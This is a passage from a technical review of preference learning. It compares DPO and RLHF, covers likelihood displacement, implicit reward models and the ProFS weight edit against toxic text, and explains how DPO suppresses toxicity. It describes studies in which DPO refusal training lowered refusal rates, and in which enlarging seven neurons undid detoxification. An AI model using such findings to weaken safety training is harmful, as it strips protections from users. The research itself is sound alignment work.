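In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it by training three models on a single prompt. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen and rejected responses were one word each. When the chosen word was "No" and the rejected word was "Never", the probability of "No" in the smallest model, OLMo-1B, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the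 probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

Razin and colleagues traced the harmful cases to the vectors that a model uses to represent its tokens. The update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, and this subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common. In a made-up example with two dimensions, let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the state in that direction changes each word's score by the product of the two vectors, which is −1 for "No", −3 for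 "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (The example leaves out the changes that training also makes to the vectors themselves.)

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes DPO's unexpected behaviour to a different mechanism, the "squeezing effect" of pushing probabilities down. When an update lowers the probability of an unlikely token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities, so most of the gain goes to whichever token the model already favoured. That token may be neither of the two in the pair.

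### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in safety training. They gave unsafe prompts to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most of them, and had each model write two responses per prompt. If an automatic judge found that exactly one response was a refusal, that response was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, solely to make it refuse.

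Training reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the training prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals, much like "No" and "Never", and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also made the chosen one less likely.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers computed a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They added up the vectors at each position of the chosen response to get C, and did the same for the rejected response to get R. The score is C · R − C · C, which is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on two general preference datasets, training on groups of pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the chosen responses' probabilities, while training on the groups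 with the lowest scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits separating the two responses predicted little, although earlier work had suspected pairs that differ by only a few edits.

For the refusal data, they used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates began to fall again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the fall but increased refusals less than the filter did.

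Discarding at least 85% of the labels is a serious drawback, although the labels in this experiment came from models and cost little. The experiment was also small and covered a single behaviour. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use. It is most dangerous when a model already does what the developer wants and both responses in most pairs do too.

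### When the two methods should agree

Displacement is a fault of DPO's loss, but it doesn't explain what a reward model adds. RLHF usually outperforms DPO in comparisons, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes as a puzzle. A reward model learns from the pairs, so it can't hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. The policy's new responses add none either, because nobody judges them. RLHF should therefore be at best a roundabout way of doing what DPO does.

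Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same policy if training always finds the best solution and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also derived an equivalence between the standard forms of RLHF and DPO. They added that both suffer from wrong labels, over-optimization and a bias towards long responses, so removing the reward model doesn't solve these problems.

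In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when the models aren't expressive enough. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect training, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | The policy model can express the best policy | The policy model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model can express the true reward** | RLHF and DPO are equal | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
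| **The reward model cannot** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they are equal if both models can express the same rewards |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy within that limit. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the pairs, which may not earn the most reward. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF trains the policy on incorrect scores, and DPO avoids that error. This second case is the strongest theoretical argument for DPO, because a reward model can only add error if the policy could have learned everything from the pairs.

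Shi and colleagues think the policy is more often the limited one. A reward model judges a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it must learn how promising an unfinished response is. After "Rinse it in", for example, the right probabilities for "hot" and "cold" depend on the scores of all the ways the response could continue, and on how likely the reference model is to write each of them. This is more complicated to learn than the score, even if the score follows a simple rule.

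DPO also takes more data. Suppose a response has 1,000 measurable features and people's preferences depend on only 50 of them. In a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on n preference pairs can have an error roughly proportional to 50 × log(1,000), or 345, divided by n. DPO's error is roughly proportional to 1,000 divided by n, because the policy's task depends on the other features too. But the reward model reaches its faster rate only with a method that finds the 50 relevant features, which is hard to compute. With the practical alternative, the reward model's guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of n, so with enough data that guarantee is worse than DPO's.

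Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than DPO with a limited policy and the true reward, while DPO did better with a full policy and a limited reward model. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which the researchers attributed to an especially weak reward model. These results match the theory, but the experiments used online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs during training. They therefore don't show how the methods compare on one fixed set of pairs.

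In a separate test, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and checked how well each had learned the preferences. The reward model outperformed the DPO policy as the number of comparisons fell.

Their theory may also explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it at summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that one of these comparisons used a small, briefly trained reward model. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which RLHF outperformed DPO once the researchers had tuned PPO carefully. A developer with a poor reward model or little time for tuning could reasonably expect DPO to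 do better.

### Judging responses outside the training data

A DPO policy's implicit reward can rank responses just as a reward model can, so the two can be compared after training on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on one of three preference datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. Neither had an advantage on the dataset they were trained on, but the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments on the other datasets. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average, and 7% at worst, across five kinds of change in the data.

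A few points of accuracy can matter a good deal when training relies on the score. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds on new responses from the model, ranked by either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. They measured how often an automatic judge, used in place of people, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's. The first round of DPO had raised this rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

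Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to judge, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether this difference in difficulty could explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy. They trained models on pairs of correct and incorrect routes through a network, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the same policy couldn't write a single correct route. A policy can therefore learn to judge without learning to write, so the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the implicit reward's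 lower accuracy, though it may still explain why DPO produces weaker policies.

Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so training can raise the reward for one wording and leave the reward for another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it.

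In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favor disagreement in the paraphrases.

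With realistic data, the differences were smaller and did not all favour the separate reward model. The researchers trained six pairs of models on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons. On new examples of the same kind, the separate reward models were 75.2% accurate and the implicit ones 64.6%, a much larger gap than Lin and colleagues had found on familiar data. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, the separate models were 66.5% accurate and the implicit ones 60.2%. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did better, at 72.0% compared with 62.1%, and the researchers don't know why. Developers therefore can't assume that a separate reward model will transfer better from chat preferences to a very different subject.

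### New responses, reused scores and wrong labels

A reward model can score any number of new responses without further human work. Developers can also use it to filter data or to pick the best of several answers after training. DPO's implicit reward can do the same, though less reliably on unfamiliar wording. To measure how much the new responses help, a researcher has to separate their effect from that of the reward model itself.

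Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, came close to doing this. They took prompts and responses from Anthropic's public dataset and relabeled the pairs with a strong reward model, so that they knew the true preferences. They then compared three ways of training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on these pairs, using the same reward model to judge the results.

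The first is ordinary DPO. The second, iterative DPO, trains a reward model on the pairs, has the policy write several new responses to each prompt, and applies DPO to the best and worst of them according to the reward model. The third, DP3O, is the paper's own method. It trains the same kind of reward model but uses it to change the target for each original pair, without generating new responses. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, and the method weights this equally with the person's label, the target is 85% instead of 100%. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the responses, while ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Both responses can still become less likely, because this loss also depends only on the gap.

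| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the chosen responses in the data | Wins against the starting model, 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 16.8% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O and ordinary DPO train on the same responses, so the improvement from the first row to the second must come from the reward model. Passing the labels through a reward model can therefore help even though it adds no information. One reason may be that a reward model is less able to memorise mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a DPO policy could memorise all of them, while a reward model of the same size did no better than guessing. The further improvement from DP3O to iterative DPO probably comes mostly from the new responses. It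 is the larger of the two improvements when measured against the chosen responses in the data.

The flipped labels also show the risk of relying on a second model. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO won 67.2% of comparisons with the starting model, slightly more than DPO's 66.0%. With 45% flipped, its win rate was 24.4% after the first round, 18.7% after the second and 16.8% after the third, while DPO barely improved on the starting model. The reward model had learned very little from such labels, but iterative DPO treated its choices as certain and trained on the most extreme ones.

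Few real datasets are that noisy, judging by how often Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other. The experiment also favours reward models in one respect, because its true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, whereas raters with different aims often make choices that don't fit it.

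## Toxic text removed by editing weights instead of training on pairs

Preference pairs can also be used to change a model without any training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) developed ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), mainly to stop models from writing insults, obscenities and other toxic text. The method, introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, compares a model's internal activity on the two texts in each pair, finds the directions that separate them, and removes those directions from some of the weights. On GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, the edit took 16 seconds with 500 pairs, while DPO took 187 seconds on the same hardware.

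### Pairs that a machine wrote

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built these 24,576 pairs by machine for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of how DPO works, and nobody chose between the two texts in each pair. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and GPT-2 medium continued each one twice. Its ordinary continuation became the preferred, non-toxic text. For the toxic text they used PPLM, a technique that pushes a model's internal state towards a chosen attribute as it generates text. A simple classifier, trained on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, set the direction of the push. Human judgment could enter the pairs only through those labels.

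The machine-generated text did not always match its label. Uppaal and colleagues print a pair in which both texts are about national netball associations. The one labeled toxic reports that the associations have cancelled an upcoming World Series, and it contains nothing offensive.

### From pairs to an edit

Inside a language model, a long list of numbers, or vector, represents the text so far. In GPT-2 medium it has 1,024 numbers, and each of the model's 24 layers adds something to it. Part of each addition comes from a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which holds 4,096 fixed "value vectors" and adds them together in amounts that depend on the text:

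MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Many value vectors make recognisable groups of words more likely. Lee and colleagues found one that promotes swear words and another that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

ProFS edits these value vectors one layer at a time. It first runs both texts of every pair through the model and records a vector for each text. It then subtracts the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair, and the differences form the rows of a matrix T₀.

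The next step protects ordinary language. ProFS averages the vectors of the non-toxic texts to get a mean, μ, which mostly reflects punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". It then removes the part of every difference that lies along μ:

T = T₀ (I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

ProFS then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that finds the directions along which the rows of a matrix are longest overall. It keeps the top k of these singular vectors, s₁ to sₖ, and combines them into a projection matrix P = s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₖsₖᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P picks out the part of it that lies along those directions. The edit subtracts that part from every value vector in the layer:

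W' = (I − P)W

where W holds the value vectors as columns. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the removed direction is (1, 0). A value vector of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), and so does one of (−3, 1). The edited MLP can no longer add anything along that direction, positive or negative.

Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by looking up the tokens it makes most likely. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first two singular vectors corresponded to swear words and other rude language, and the third and fourth to general topics such as news and politics. They therefore removed two directions per layer from this model, after cross-validation, and ten from each of the larger models they tested. They warn that a poor choice of directions can badly damage the model's abilities.

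### Why subtraction should isolate toxicity

The method rests on a factor model, which treats each text's vector as a sum of separate ingredients:

toxic text = a₁μ + Bf + Cg + noise

non-toxic text = a₂μ + Cg + noise

The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f measures how much of each the text contains. C and g represent the topic in the same way. Both texts in a pair have the same topic, so Cg cancels when ProFS subtracts one from the other. Removing the mean direction then eliminates the difference in common words, which leaves the toxic part and some noise. If there were no noise, the top singular vectors would span exactly the toxic directions, apart from any component along μ.

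Real pairs fit this model only approximately. The two netball texts begin with the same words and then report different events, so their topics do not fully cancel. This may be why topics appeared as the third and fourth singular vectors.

More pairs help to separate the toxic part from the noise. For a single toxic direction and simple random noise, Uppaal and colleagues give a bound on the error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of the vectors. When D is 1,024, this sum falls from 0.17 for 50 pairs to 0.08 for 500 and 0.06 for 1,000, so most of the reduction comes from the first 500 pairs.

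### One step of DPO with less noise

Uppaal and colleagues also connect the edit to DPO. They consider a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y depends on an internal vector h through a single weight matrix W:

p(y | h) ∝ exp(w_yᵀ W h)

where w_y is the output vector for token y. The first DPO update to W is then proportional to the average over all pairs of

w₊h₊ᵀ − w₋h₋ᵀ

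with + for the chosen text and − for the rejected one. If the factor model holds, this average contains the toxic directions mixed with common words, topics and noise. DPO relies on a large number of pairs to average out the noise. ProFS takes the same kind of difference but keeps only the strongest directions, so Uppaal and colleagues describe it as a denoised version of a single DPO step.

The ProFS paper checked this on GPT-2 by computing the actual first DPO update from 8, 32 and 128 pairs and measuring how much of it lay along the directions that ProFS removes. The overlap was far larger than for a random matrix. It grew with the number of pairs and was larger in later layers.

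However, the derivation cancels the terms that make the probabilities add up to 1, and these cancel exactly only if h₊ and h₋ are the same. They are the same where the two texts first diverge, but after that point the formula is an approximation. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the direction in which DPO pushes the model's internal state depends on which two tokens differ, as it did with "No" and "Never". These tokens vary from pair to pair, so treating all the pushes as one shared direction requires a further approximation.

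Similar equivalences hold for steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that one step of gradient descent on a simple preference loss has the same effect as steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a more general equivalence between steering and weight changes, but it holds only to first order, meaning for small changes. A full DPO run takes many steps, and these results don't determine what model it produces.

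### Results on GPT-2 medium

To test the edit, Uppaal and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored its continuations with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. They also measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Pairs used | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
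|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without removing the mean | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO with a quarter of the pairs, but slightly increased perplexity. For the last row, the researchers left the mean direction in the differences, so the edit deleted it from the weights along with the toxic directions. This model had the lowest toxicity score, but it continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and an invented Latin name. Detoxify gives nonsense a low score, so a toxicity score means little without a measure of language quality.

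The choice of layers mattered too. The main result comes from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised the toxicity score to 74.6%, and editing all 24 left it at 49.8% with a perplexity of 46.

ProFS has its clearest advantage over DPO when there are few pairs. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered the toxicity score to 30.6%, while DPO barely changed it (47.4%). Using more than 500 pairs hardly improved ProFS, which is consistent with the error bound.

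DPO can reduce toxicity much more than it did in this comparison. Lee and colleagues used it to train the same model on about 6,000 of the pairs and lowered the model's toxicity score from 45.3% to 20.8%, as measured by a different classifier. That is a reduction of 54%, compared with 44% for ProFS and 24% for DPO in the table. A developer with thousands of clean pairs may get a larger reduction from DPO than from ProFS, although the different classifiers make this a rough comparison.

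Uppaal and colleagues also tried the edit on broader preferences, using Mistral 7B and 500 pairs from the HH-Golden dataset. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's responses to the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a model trained with DPO. The pairs come from data that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, but HH-Golden replaces every chosen response with one by GPT-4. The crowdworkers therefore never compared the two responses in each pair, and the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses may simply be GPT-4's style.

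Uppaal and colleagues present one continuation from this edited model as an example of refusal, but a judge might have to define success loosely to agree. Asked how to build a fake banking website to steal colleagues' passwords, the model first replied that the user can't. It then added that the user could try, would probably succeed and would probably get caught.

### Why swapped labels barely matter

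To test the effect of wrong labels, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in a growing share of 500 pairs, then trained GPT-2 medium with DPO or edited it with ProFS.

| Share of pairs swapped | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, DPO had no benefit, and with 50% wrong it made the model slightly more toxic than the original. ProFS worked almost as well as before.

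For example, suppose three pairs give the difference vectors (2, 0.2), (1.8, −0.1) and (2.2, 0), where the first coordinate measures toxicity. Their average is (2, 0.03), which points clearly towards toxicity. Swapping the texts in the second pair reverses its difference to (−1.8, 0.1), and the average becomes (0.8, 0.1), so one wrong label out of three removes 60% of the toxicity signal. DPO's first update is an average of this kind, so wrong labels cancel correct ones in the same way.

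SVD doesn't use the average. Its directions depend only on the Gram matrix, TᵀT, which adds up the products of the coordinates within each difference:

| Entry of the Gram matrix | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate squared | 4 + 3.24 + 4.84 = 12.08 | 4 + 3.24 + 4.84 = 12.08 |
| First times second | 0.4 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.22 | 0.4 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.22 |
| Second coordinate squared | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.05 |

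Reversing a difference changes the sign of both its coordinates, and the two minus signs cancel in every product. So the top direction is about (1, 0.02) in both cases, and the edit removes it. In practice a swap has some effect, because ProFS calculates the mean direction μ from the texts marked as non-toxic, but the effect is slight because the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction.

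The same algebra implies that the edit barely uses the labels, though Uppaal and colleagues present the result as robustness to label noise. If a developer marked the toxic text as preferred in every pair, ProFS would still produce a less toxic model, because it removes whatever differs most between the paired texts, whichever one people preferred. This is an inference from the mathematics, but it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how developers build the pairs.

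The method suits toxicity because, in the factor model, toxic text has a component that ordinary text lacks, so deleting that component brings the model closer to ordinary text. Many preferences don't have this one-sided structure. If the pairs contrasted warm replies with cold ones, the edit would delete the whole direction between warm and cold. This would reduce the model's ability to be either, and could not make it warmer.

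Ordinary preference pairs also differ in many ways at once. In thousands of pairs like the bloodstain example, the largest difference might be length. The edit would then weaken whatever the MLPs contribute to length, even though people had preferred the longer responses. A developer could guard against this by checking which tokens each direction promotes, as Uppaal and colleagues did. This works well for swear words, but no list of tokens would obviously represent a quality like "gives me steps to follow".

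The machine-made pairs may also be unusually easy for ProFS, which relies on finding a few directions that separate toxic texts from non-toxic ones. PPLM created the toxic texts by using a linear classifier to shift GPT-2's internal state. Pairs that people wrote or chose might not separate as cleanly.

### How DPO suppresses toxicity

ProFS deletes toxic directions from the weights it edits, whereas DPO leaves those directions almost untouched. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO and found that every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The value vectors that promote toxic words all remained, but the model used them less.

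Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector and a value vector. The more closely the model's current internal vector matches the key, the more of the value vector the MLP adds. DPO had shifted the internal vector away from the toxic keys, so the MLP rarely added the toxic values. Lee and colleagues describe this as learning an offset that bypasses the toxic regions.

The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset they produced. Most neurons in GPT-2 are inactive at any moment, and an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation. Multiplying the changes by these negative activations reversed their direction.

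Because the toxic neurons remained, Lee and colleagues could easily undo the training. They enlarged the key vectors of seven neurons tenfold, which made those neurons respond to a wider range of internal vectors. The toxicity score rose from 20.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the original 45.3%, while perplexity stayed the same. They suggest the KL penalty may be why DPO changed the weights so little.

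Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later confirmed that DPO makes small, scattered changes, but found that quieting the toxic neurons explains only a small part of its effect. They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, and the highest figure was for GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied.

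The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity by a smaller total amount. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO or further. They then imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to a linear classifier. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text.

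Deleting individual neurons doesn't solve the problem either. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, and the toxicity score fell by only eight percentage points. In Qwen3-0.6B, a newer small model, it fell by four. Other value vectors can combine to produce the same words, and a vector that promotes harmless words can promote toxic ones when its activation is negative. This favours ProFS's approach of removing a direction from every value vector in a layer, including those that look harmless.

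ProFS should also resist the reversal that Lee and colleagues used, because an edited neuron's value vector has no component left along the deleted directions, however strongly the neuron responds. But attention, the other main component of each layer, and the MLPs in unedited layers can still write along those directions, and further training could restore the deleted parts. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) offers another defence, which keeps preference training but uses it to make a model's safe behaviour depend less on a small group of neurons.

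### Larger models and newer methods

Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and on GPT-2 medium. They report that it almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO did, again using 500 pairs to DPO's 2,000. Average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a percentage point of the original. On Mistral 7B, for example, it fell from 64.2% to 63.6%.

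Duan and colleagues ran an independent test on newer and larger models, using the same numbers of pairs. The toxicity scores below are for English prompts.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 10.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.4% | 29.1% | 23.1% | 15.8 | 15.2 | 18.8 |
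| Qwen3-14B | 46.9% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in three of the four models. On a second set of prompts, in several languages, each method did better on two models. ProFS had higher perplexity every time and scored lower on a separate measure of fluency, by a wide margin on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. The edit therefore still reduces toxicity at this size, but it harms the model's language more than DPO does.

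Duan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ProFS's layer-by-layer approach. In Qwen3-0.6B, the top directions in the middle layers corresponded to swear words, while those in the first and last layers corresponded to unrelated tokens such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Where a layer represents toxicity only weakly, the differences between texts are mostly noise, and ProFS deletes the noise instead.

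Their own method, GLOSS, gathers candidate directions from all layers and checks the tokens each promotes against a list of bad words. It keeps only the directions with many matches, combines them into a toxic subspace and deletes that subspace from the MLPs. GLOSS had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than ProFS on all four models in the table. Without the word list, its perplexity on Qwen3-8B rose from 11.4 to 15.2. The list identifies which differences are unwanted, which is information that SVD discards. It also limits the edit to what a list of words can capture, though Duan and colleagues note that a classifier could replace it.

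Changing the weights may not be necessary. Duan and colleagues also tested Self-Examination, a prompting method, and its toxicity scores on the English prompts were within five percentage points of GLOSS's on every model. Self-Examination had almost no effect on perplexity or fluency.

Other methods use the contrast between paired responses to change a model's behaviour, while keeping track of which response people prefer. According to *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), an established way to build a steering vector is to average the differences in the model's activity over hundreds of preference pairs. The average keeps its sign, so it can push a model towards the preferred behaviour, but wrong labels weaken it, as they did in the three-pair example. The paper argues that such averages often represent the target behaviour inaccurately, and instead trains the vector on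 the pairs with a preference loss. *YaPO* (2026) trains sparse vectors in a similar way, aiming to make each part easier to interpret.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* combines training with a direct edit to the weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weight changes from the first's. A developer can add the result to the model's weights to strengthen the behaviour or subtract it to weaken it. The method has been useful against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

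Jafari and colleagues move further from a fixed direction by using DPO to train small additions to the weights of a model's attention components, so that the effect varies with the text. The training pairs cover many concepts, and the prompt names the one to apply. The method was tested on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Without further training for each task, it beat the best existing method on all six models in two benchmarks and on three of them in a third. But it loses the simplicity that made ProFS attractive, because it again needs gradient training and correct labels.

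None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their edit works on larger ones.

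## Highlighted passages turned into small rewrites

A local rewrite changes only the criticised part of a response, which avoids most of the incidental differences between the responses in an ordinary preference pair. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) builds such rewrites from passages that annotators highlighted. Human judges preferred a model trained on these rewrites to one trained on ordinary comparisons, although the two models also differed in other respects.

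### From highlights to pairs

Each response was a long answer about a Yelp review, a news article, a Wikipedia page or a research paper on AI. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each document, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice. Four annotators compared the answers and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. For each highlight they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and could add their own. They also picked the better answer overall.

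The dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. The average highlight is about 80 words long, so many cover whole sentences or paragraphs. When all four annotators marked the same responses, they hardly ever agreed on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't treat this as noise, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might well have endorsed each other's highlights.

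Highlighting took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses with the full procedure, 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent when they only picked a winner. They probably had to look for faults anyway to compare two long answers. The full procedure gives about ten preference pairs instead of the one that comes from picking a winner.

To make the extra pairs, CH-Wang and colleagues gave the Llama model its own response, the source document, and one annotator's highlights and reasons. They told it to fix one disliked passage at a time, keeping the earlier fixes. A response with three disliked passages therefore produced a chain of four versions. Each pair of neighbouring versions became a preference pair, with the later version as the chosen response. If a rewrite changed too much of the text, the researchers discarded the chain and generated a new one.

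### Which pairs produced the best model

CH-Wang and colleagues compared these stepwise pairs with three alternatives. Ordinary pairs used the annotators' choice between two answers. First edits paired the original response with the version that fixed only its first disliked passage, and full rewrites paired it with the final version. Each alternative provided 277 pairs, so the researchers also trained one model on a sample of 277 stepwise pairs.

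People then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers summarised the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. An automatic judge scored answers to 138 prompts.

| Training | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from stepwise edits | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
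| Supervised fine-tuning on final rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sample of 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) | 1629 |

Human judges preferred stepwise edits to the base model, supervised fine-tuning and ordinary pairs, with intervals that exclude zero, though only just for ordinary pairs. The intervals for the comparisons with first edits and full rewrites include zero. They are wide because people made only 263 comparisons, about 12 for each pair of models. The automatic judge's ratings also distinguished stepwise edits from first edits, but not from full rewrites.

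The model trained on ordinary pairs started from the base model and used DPO, while the models trained on rewrites started from the supervised fine-tuned model and used a different loss. CH-Wang and colleagues chose each loss by its results on separate validation data. Supervised fine-tuning hadn't raised the Elo score, so the different starting point may not have mattered much, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs because the starting model and loss also differed.

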